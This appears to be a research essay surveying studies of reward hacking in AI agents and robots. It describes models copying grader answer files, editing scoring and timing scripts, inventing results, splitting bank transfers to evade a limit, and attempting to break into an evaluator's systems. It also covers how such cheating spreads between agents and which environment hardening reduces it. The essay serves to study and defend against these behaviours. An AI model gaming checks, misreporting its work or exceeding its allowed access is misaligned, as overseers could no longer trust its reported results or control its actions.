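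### Thirteen models with the same three tools

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of technical work. The agents had to process data and train a small model on it, trace a fault through computer logs, speed up a program, or rebuild a dataset from fragments. Every model had a shell, a Python interpreter and a function for reading and writing files, with no network access and a limit of 15 minutes per task. The prompt did not mention cheating or monitoring.

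A program outside the agent's reach recomputed the correct answers, and another searched the record of the agent's actions for exploits. A run could therefore be correct and still count as an exploit. In one task, the agent had to pick out certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 came across the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 94 per cent of the labels. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

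The table gives the results for nine of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploits on standard tasks (%) | Exploits on harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
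| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two measured rates are zero, but with samples of this size, the true rate at which these models cheat could be as high as 1.3 per cent.

The harder tasks had more data and tighter limits, but the tools, the available shortcuts and the models' weights stayed the same. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more often. The most likely cause is that honest work now took more effort compared with cheating. Thaman also linked tasks into chains where each step needs the previous step's output. Exploits became much more common once a chain reached five steps, and the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check itself.

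Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit in four ways. One was to remove the grader's files from the agent's view, and another was to protect the code that did the scoring. The other two were to verify each step and to randomize intermediate results. Each measure alone reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 per cent to somewhere between 3.8 and 5.2 per cent. Together they reduced it to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks solved hardly moved, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. (The 13 rates on standard tasks average only 4.6 per cent, so the figure of 6.5 presumably comes from a different mix of tasks.)

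Removing a file of answers, like removing the tokamak's extra coils, reduces the set of states the agent can reach. The states an agent can reach therefore greatly affect how often it cheats. But this experiment does not show that finer control matters, because the agents had the same shell throughout and could still run almost any program in it.

### What training explains

Two models with the same tools, task and time limit have the same reachable set. If their exploit rates differ by more than luck can explain, the difference must come from how developers built and trained them, including the pretraining data, the size of the network and all later training. In Thaman's results, o3 cheated in 11.8 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in none, although they solved almost the same share of the tasks, so general ability is probably not the main reason for the difference.

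Thaman's closest comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained network. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9 per cent of runs and V3 in 0.6 per cent, and the gap was at least 11 percentage points for each of the four kinds of work. This is strong evidence that training after pretraining affects cheating, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning in particular increases it. The examples V3 learned from may have taught it not to cheat, which would explain part of the gap.

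Thaman also finds that, among the other companies' models, those trained most heavily to reason cheat more. OpenAI's and Google's models fit this pattern well, but Anthropic's fit it less clearly because the model that cheats less, Sonnet 4.5, is also newer, and Anthropic may have become better at preventing exploits.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models from before and after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through problems in writing before it answers. The study used eight test settings, three of which involve coding or a command line. In one of these three, the agent has to complete several written tasks, but one task file is empty, and the scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. The agent exploits this if it makes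 up an answer and does not mention the empty file. The other five settings do not involve code. For example, a customer-service agent can send a feedback link to friendly customers but not to angry ones, and a sales agent that is short of its quota can record a sale that breaks the rules.

In all four pairs of models, the exploit rate was higher after reasoning training, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the increase was larger in coding because much of the reasoning training used coding problems. If so, exploits may become more common in other kinds of work as developers extend reinforcement learning to that work.

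The size of the effect is uncertain. The increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, a relative of R1-Zero, was 56 per cent, whereas Thaman's figures for V3 and R1-Zero differ by a factor of 23. The two results do not conflict, because the tasks and training differed, but neither gives a general figure. Part of the increase also reflects ability, since some of the models tested before reasoning training made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to reach a point where they could cheat.

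Letting a model reason for longer on each task had a smaller effect than training it to reason. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort cheated more at the higher level, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Two Claude models cheated at least as often with no written reasoning as with a lot of it. Extra reasoning about a single task may be too weak a form of optimization to matter much compared with the thousands of rewarded attempts in training.

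The most direct evidence comes from training models on exploitable tasks. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with flawed scoring. Both reliably learned to cheat and also cheated on new tasks with a different structure. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that a model in Anthropic's large Opus class also learned to cheat after large-scale reinforcement learning in many production environments with exploitable scoring.

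Starting models differ in how readily they learn to cheat. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After training on examples of cheating instead, GPT-OSS models generalized the cheating to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. These results are consistent with the idea that an exploit's probability under the starting model largely determines how soon training finds it.

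### Old gridworlds rewritten as text

Language models can also show a gap between proxy and true reward on tasks that predate them. AI Safety Gridworlds, published in 2017, are small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Some boards have a visible reward, which serves as the proxy, and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the boards to text grids and tested four large models on them without any prior training on the boards. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, but did not describe the goal or the reward.

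On one board, a short route to the goal crosses a penalty square. The visible reward counts the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always counts it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score, and the other three models had similar gaps. But all four took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. They were probably heading for the goal, perhaps without knowing about the penalty, so the gap does not show that they took advantage of the supervisor's absence.

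Another board is a simple version of CoastRunners. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow squares in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, and it carried on after noting in its written reasoning that it was going back and forth. This loop earned a visible reward of only 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by driving proper laps. An exploit has to earn a high proxy reward, so GPT-5-mini's loop hardly qualifies.

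Ambiguity explains part of the poor performance, but apparently not all. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that the aim was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without being told this.

The paper's training experiments give clearer evidence of an exploit. Four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at first scored badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no gap between the two measures. After reinforcement learning on the visible reward, the models went back and forth over one arrow. The two largest earned a visible reward of about 22, nearly as much as Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by driving laps, but their hidden scores ended near zero.

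Çağatan and Zhao argue that the model explores too little because it is already competent. A pretrained model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward immediately. Training reinforces that behaviour before any attempt has completed a lap, so it never reinforces the better policy. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed but did not prevent the same failure on the supervisor board. Rewarding the model for less predictable text had almost no effect at one strength and made it produce nonsense at ten times that strength.

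Pretraining therefore seems to have helped these models find an exploit quickly and then kept them from finding a better one. Çağatan and Zhao did not train an agent from scratch under the same conditions, so we cannot tell whether one would have done better. The exploit is also plain. An agent that can only move between the squares of a small board can reach few states, and none of them could look as strange as a humanoid sliding on its hips.

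### Giving a chatbot the means to act

All these comparisons hold the tools fixed and change the model. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) holds the models fixed and changes the tools. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B received requests to move money in a simulated bank. The rules allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. In one condition the models could only reply in text, and in the others they had a function that made transfers. The table shows how often they broke the rules, or tried to, when they had the function.

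| Type of request | Llama 3.1 (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, such as an "internal correction" | 85 | 76 |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82 | 57 |
| Claims special authority | 44 | 26 |
| Describes an emergency | 12 | 18 |

A model without the function cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the rise from zero to 85 per cent partly follows from the experiment's design. Comparing what the models wrote with what they did is more informative. In text, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules. Mistral 7B did so for up to 18 per cent of some types of request, although the paper's abstract describes both models as fully compliant in text. When asked to move $2,000, one model refused in conversation because the amount was over the limit, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the function. Each transfer was valid by itself, like the small refunds that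 add up to a large loss.

The software blocked forbidden transfers in some runs and allowed them in others. On requests that involved arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 per cent of runs with blocking and completed one in 41 per cent of runs without it. Yu and colleagues conclude that guardrails can hide many attempted violations. That is plausible, but the gap between the two figures does not measure how many violations guardrails hide, because the software blocked nothing in the runs that produced the lower figure.

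The study shows that a model's refusals in text don't reliably predict what it does with a tool. It offers little evidence about fine-grained control, because it compares one fairly coarse function with no function. A test of granularity would compare a function that accepts any amount with one that accepts only a few fixed amounts. The rule violations also weren't exploits in the strict sense, because they didn't raise any score.

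### The same models on other benchmarks

Newer models differ even more widely. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training because they earn rewards for passing checks.

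The rates also depend heavily on the test, so a single number for how much a model cheats is misleading. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench at 11 per cent, well above the 4.1 per cent that Gray Swan measured. The next-lowest model cheated in 39 per cent of cases, and Grok in 78 per cent. Still, Grok ranked near the worst on both tests and Opus 5.5 near the best, so the difference between them is probably not specific to one benchmark.

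The UK's AI Security Institute found a narrower range of cheating rates when it tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. The rates ran from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and it attributes much of the difference in rates to training techniques.

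### Copying instead of searching

An agent can copy an exploit it sees another agent use, rather than discover one itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The agents had five simple tools for listing, reading and writing files, running the tests, and submitting their work.

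When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could also read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and tools, so training and the action space can't explain the difference.

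The record could have this effect because it shows agents a method that works and because it suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval matters. But in an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat still used it. Permission can also be enough without an example. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not told this.

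A shared record also lets agents copy an exploit without having to search for it themselves. If an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking of a certain exploit, the chance that at least one agent in a team of 256 thinks of it is about 23 per cent. Vaid planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

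Cheating did not spread on the second problem in these networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, at least before the cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how exploits spread than of how often they begin.

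### Why the exploits look familiar

Thaman sorted exploits into six categories. The most common was skipping required steps, at 31 per cent of exploits, followed by finding answers in places the agent was not supposed to use, at 24 per cent. Tampering with the evaluation made up 19 per cent. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes similar behaviour in current agents, including writing programs that contain the test answers instead of computing them. The table sets out the main kinds of exploit across the studies.

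| Kind of exploit | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping steps | Reporting invented accuracy figures for a model the agent never trained | Thaman |
| Making up an answer | Summarizing an article that is missing | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues |
| Reading answers | Copying a list that belongs to the grader | Thaman |
| Fitting the visible test | Returning whatever a faulty test expects | Vaid |
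| Repeating a rewarded step | Crossing the same arrow again and again | Çağatan and Zhao |
| Tampering with checks | Changing a timing test so that a program looks faster | Thaman |

Comparing models with the same tools shows why some cheat more than others, but not why their exploits are of these kinds. The differences between the cheating rates of Thaman's 13 models could have been the same even if limited tools had ruled out every bizarre exploit for all of them. To learn what the tools contribute, researchers would need to give the same model finer and coarser tools and compare the kinds of exploit it finds.

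Some indirect evidence suggests that coarse tools are not the main reason these agents favour familiar exploits. Thaman's agents had a shell and a Python interpreter, and they still mostly skipped steps or read answers. Their written reasoning suggests that they treated these shortcuts as ordinary problem-solving. Where the reasoning was visible, the agents explicitly justified 72 per cent of exploits, often by saying that the shortcut would save time. This fits the idea that pretraining makes familiar forms of cheating likely. But the tasks also contained easy shortcuts, and an agent that can copy the answer from a nearby file has no need to look for a stranger exploit.

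The counting method may also miss unusual exploits. Thaman's software looked for known signs, such as an agent reading a protected file, and Thaman warns that it could miss new strategies. Collections of anecdotes tend to include the strangest exploits, while a benchmark with fixed categories mostly records the kinds its designers already know about. This difference probably somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the bizarre exploits of older agents and the ordinary ones of modern agents.

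### Whether tampering with the evaluator is extreme

Most of the exploits in these studies are clearly not extreme. An invented summary or a copied answer leaves the computer in an ordinary state. Tampering with the evaluator is the hardest kind to classify, because it changes how the score is produced.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents based on two open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, to improve machine-learning programs, and left the evaluation script among the files the agents could edit. Without being told to cheat, the agents changed the script in half of the attempts, but they never tried to read the test data during training. When the researchers calculated the score with a protected copy of the script, the changes no longer affected the result, but the median running time rose by 25 to 31 per cent.

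That rate should be treated with some caution. It was exactly one half for both models, and two agent designs were equally represented, so one design may have always edited the script while the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen also counted every edit to the script as attempted tampering. But the reported scores were often well above the true ones when agents could edit the script, which means many of the edits did inflate the results.

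Tampering easily separates the proxy from the true reward, as an extreme state requires, because once an agent has rewritten the scoring script, its score need not depend on the quality of its work. In an ordinary training run, the result may well also be far outside what the designers pictured, since they assume that their own code calculates the reward, much as the StarCraft researchers assumed that their agents were fighting the battle.

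However, the designers of these benchmarks expected tampering and wrote software to detect it. Tampering usually results in only an edited file and a suspiciously good score, which any dishonest programmer could produce. The change can also be slight. One of Thaman's agents planned to adjust how many times a timing test repeated so that a speed improvement would look larger. Because the definition depends on what designers expect, tampering becomes less extreme as more of them learn to look for it.

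The case against seems stronger for the benchmarks in this section than for systems whose designers never imagined that the agent could reach the evaluator. FunSearch, one such system, altered the stored answer in the computer's memory.

An incident at the AI Security Institute came closer to an extreme state than anything in the benchmark results. The Decoder reports that a setup mistake had made one of the cybersecurity tasks impossible to solve. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The people who wrote the task presumably did not anticipate this. The attempt seems to have failed, so it earned no reward and was not an exploit in the strict sense, but the institute thinks it might have succeeded against weaker defences. To get that far, the model needed only an internet connection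 and the ability to run code, not fine-grained control.

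## Pretrained agents given fine-grained controls

Most language-model agents are pretrained and use fairly coarse tools, so either could explain why their exploits look familiar. Agents that first learn from demonstrations and then control a mouse or a robot's joints help separate the two explanations. If strange exploits require learning from scratch, these agents should find none, but if fine control is enough, they should find some despite their earlier training.

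### Crafting tables that did not exist

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent used a mouse and keyboard and acted 20 times a second, so a ten-minute attempt took 12,000 actions. It could move the mouse by 11 amounts along each axis, with finer steps for small movements because crafting requires precise clicks. Together with the keys, this gave about 520,000 possible actions at each step.

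The researchers paid people to play Minecraft while software recorded their actions. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer a player's action from the frames before and after it. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then trained a second network, the foundation model, to imitate the players. Finally, they trained a copy of the foundation model further on videos of the first five minutes of new games, producing what they call the early-game model.

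The agent was then trained with reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe. A crafting table and a wooden pickaxe earned 1 point each, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. The items that come before diamonds were worth up to 24 points in total.

Dharna and colleagues describe how the agent that started from the foundation model exploited this reward. Minecraft has a recipe book that helps players craft items. If the agent clicked on an item in the book and closed its inventory before the game had filled in the crafting grid, the item appeared in the inventory anyway. The agent could not use the item, and the game did not record it as crafted, but the reward program counted it as obtained. The agent learned to collect the point for a crafting table this way without using any wood, but it then lacked the real table it needed to make a wooden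 pickaxe.

This "phantom crafting" fits the definition of an extreme state fairly well. The designers had not anticipated an inventory with a non-working item, and once the agent had such an item, the reward no longer measured its progress. The exploit is also more like the Q\*bert bug than like copying answers from a grader's file.

Fine-grained control probably made the exploit possible. Earlier Minecraft agents often had a single command for crafting, which would give them no chance to close the inventory halfway through. Replacing the mouse with such a command would probably have removed the exploit, although nobody has reported trying this.

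An agent with the same controls but random starting weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably. Getting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which an agent that attacks at random half the time would manage about once in 10¹⁸ tries. The low reward suggests that the agent never learned phantom crafting either, though its controls allowed it. Human data therefore led one agent to a strange exploit that the agent trained from scratch apparently missed. This comparison rests on a single training run of each kind.

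### What the early-game videos changed

Phantom crafting did not appear when training started from the early-game model. That agent's reward reached 25, compared with about 13 for the agent that started from the foundation model. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 per cent of attempts and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57 per cent of attempts and a diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent.

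The researchers think the early-game model had a stronger tendency to gather materials and craft properly. Before reinforcement learning, the foundation model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and the extra videos raised its rate by a factor of 2.5. A real table gives access to as many as 20 further points before any diamonds. If an agent rarely makes one, it rarely earns those points, so training does little to favor proper crafting over the glitch. An agent that makes real tables often soon learns that a phantom table loses it far more than it saves.

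On this account, the human data protected the agent by making the intended route more likely. The 70,000 hours of general play were not enough until a much smaller set of relevant videos was added.

A penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy played a part too, but it was not the usual one. Baker and colleagues used

KL(π_pretrained ‖ π),

which reverses the order of the two policies in the standard penalty. Suppose the agent gives half its probability to an action that the pretrained policy never takes, and divides the other half as the pretrained policy would. The reversed penalty is then only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, whereas the standard one would be infinite. The reversed penalty therefore discourages an agent from forgetting old skills but does little to stop it from learning new tricks. Its weight also shrank during training, from 0.2 to about 0.03. Without it, the agent that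 started from the early-game model learned to obtain only the four items it could already get: logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

The two accounts of the foundation-model run do not quite match. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers blamed phantom crafting for the agent's failure to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe. In the original paper, the agent mines iron ore and makes furnaces but fails to smelt iron, which Baker and colleagues attribute to the low starting probability of smelting. Since mining stone requires a real wooden pickaxe, that agent can't have relied on phantom tables all the time. The accounts may describe different runs. The exploit did occur, but it is less certain how much it held the agent back.

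### Language models that control joints

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models from Anthropic and other companies on a range of mostly simulated robots. Depending on the test, a model could set forces or torques itself at every step, write a Python program to set them, train a new policy with reinforcement learning, or give instructions to an existing robot policy. The study therefore tested the same pretrained models with finer and coarser controls.

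The average score across robots and tasks ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Models mostly failed when they had to control the robot directly. With a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, where a typical task was to put a plate on the stove, success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent (11 successes in 200 attempts). Even in this test, the models only had to choose how the gripper should move, not set the torque at each joint.

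Legged robots were harder still. No model got a humanoid with 29 joints to stand up from the floor, although newer models were better at keeping it balanced once upright. Several models wrote programs that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds. The researchers paused the simulator while a model chose each action, because controlling these robots in real time takes about 83 actions a second and the models managed fewer than one.

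The language models did far better on the kitchen tasks with help from MolmoAct, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model still did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because some overrode good proposals.

Berman and colleagues report no exploits, but this is weak evidence that pretrained models avoid them. The study measured success and progress, and its appendix describes no check for unintended behaviour. There was also very little optimization under direct control, because the models' weights did not change and a model could improve only by learning from earlier events in the test. Most tests had 35 attempts, far too few to reveal a rare exploit. A model that can't get a humanoid off the floor is also unlikely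 to find a fast new way to slide it along.

Exploits seem more likely in the tests in which models trained a new policy, because the language model wrote the reward and the policy started from scratch with direct control of the joints. But these runs lasted at most four hours, and the researchers scored the finished policy on the real task, so a policy that exploited a badly written reward would have received a low score, like one that had failed to learn. The study dates from July 2026, so newer models may do better.

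### Robots that learn from demonstrations first

Other researchers start with a robot policy trained on demonstrations and improve it with reinforcement learning, which adds much more of the optimization that the direct-control tests lacked. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model that outputs movements as tokens from a set of 256. A model that acts through tokens can therefore still have fairly fine control of a robot.

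In one simulated task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping the can, moving it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can into place instead. It also learned to push in another task, where it had to place one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", for a shortcut that uses pushing. The robot earned the same reward for any successful attempt, however it moved the object.

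Pushcut shows that reinforcement learning can take a policy beyond its demonstrations, but pushing the can is far from extreme. A person in a hurry might do the same. Pushing counts as an exploit only if the designers cared how the policy moved the can, for example because a full one might spill. The policy may have discovered pushing by accident, since a clumsy attempt to grasp a can may nudge it towards the pot.

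How much the policy could learn depended heavily on where it started. The table gives average success rates on five tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 25.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.2 | 50.4 |

Without demonstrations of the task, the policy never succeeded, so training had nothing to reinforce. On an easier set of tasks, with just one demonstration of each, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 48.9 to 96.9 per cent.

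The type of reward may also explain why such robots have produced few strange exploits. *PolicyTrim* (2026) reports that existing work training VLA models with GRPO bases the reward only on whether the robot succeeds or fails. A robot trained this way, like the booking agent in τ-bench, gets no extra reward for extreme behavior once it has succeeded.

A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour is a less likely explanation here. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that SimpleVLA-RL dropped the KL penalty, and attributes poor and sometimes unstable training on a shirt-folding task to this change. Without the penalty, training could have moved the policy far from the demonstrations, but in the cases Li and colleagues describe, the policy went only as far as pushing.

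### Rewards from a model that watches the robot

Exploits are easier to find when a learned model judges the robot from camera images. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to improve a policy that had already learned, through supervised training, to open the middle of three drawers. A reward model called Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight images of each attempt. For comparison, the researchers repeated the PPO training with other rewards, including the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open. The table shows how often the robot succeeded and how often it opened the upper drawer instead.

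| Reward | Success (%) | Wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 23.1 | 25.7 |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 |
| Robometer with edited images | 31.3 | 16.0 |

Robometer increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures, so someone who tracked only the success rate would have thought training was going well. The starting policy, the controls and the training method were the same in every row, so the reward caused the difference. The effect carried over to a physical robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials before this training and 24.2 per cent afterwards.

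The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why. It multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose that 17 per cent of attempts succeed, 14 per cent open the wrong drawer and 69 per cent achieve little. If the first two outcomes score 0.8, the last scores 0.1, and β is 0.5, then successes rise to about 35 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to about 29 per cent. Opening the wrong drawer can become more common without scoring higher than opening the right one, as long as it scores higher than the failures it replaces.

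Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which version of a block-stacking task would go wrong. In that version, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 69 per cent of attempts after training, up from 20 per cent before. In the two other versions, training removed the error. As a remedy, the researchers redrew the images with every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place. The images given to Robometer then no longer showed the wrong drawer open, and training with them had almost the same effect as training with the simulator's record.

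Anybody would recognise this exploit, despite the robot's fine control. It was already common before reinforcement learning began, so training amplified it and did not depend on finding anything new. Each run had only 5,040 attempts, and a much longer search might have produced something stranger.

General-purpose models show similar weaknesses when they act as judges. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supply the reward for robot training, most failures are reward hacking. The models repeatedly give partial credit when an object is merely close to its target or lined up with it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on such rewards for a nut-assembly task collected more and more reward without completing the task. These exploits closely resemble that of the simulated hand that hovered in front of an object, although that agent had learned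 from scratch. The judge's errors probably explain the resemblance better than whether the agents were pretrained.

### The missing comparison

The table gives one example for each combination of start and controls.

| | Fine controls | Coarse controls |
|---|---|---|
| Blank start | A humanoid slides along on its hips | A Q\*bert agent sets off a bug worth nearly a million points |
| Pretrained start | A Minecraft agent obtains a crafting table that does not work | A language model steps back and forth over one arrow on a small board |

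Three of the four agents reached a state that their designers had not expected. The exception was the language model on the small board, which had few states to reach. So agents can find strange exploits whether they are pretrained or start from scratch, and whether their controls are fine or coarse. But we can't tell from the table which combination produces these exploits most often, because the four agents also had different environments, rewards and amounts of training. The Minecraft agent is also hard to classify, because it acted often and had many controls but moved its mouse in fixed steps.

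No study appears to have compared exploit counts across all four combinations of controls (fine or coarse) and starts (pretrained or from scratch) in the same environment, with the same reward and amount of training. The Minecraft experiment comes closest, but it tested three different starts with only fine-grained controls, and had only one main run from each start.

The humanoid would be a good choice for the full experiment. Half the agents could start with random weights and half with a policy trained to copy recorded human movement. Within each group, half could set all 17 torques at every step, while the rest chose from a few torque levels and held each choice for ten steps. The agents with fine controls should also be able to take every coarse action. The pretrained agents would need to learn human movement with the controls they would later use, because a change of controls could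 undo the benefit of pretraining.

The experiment would need many runs of each combination. If 20 per cent of runs with one combination and 5 per cent with another produced an extreme exploit, researchers would need about 75 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With enough runs, they could also test whether the effect of pretraining depends on the controls. For example, extreme exploits might become rare only when an agent had both pretraining and coarse controls.
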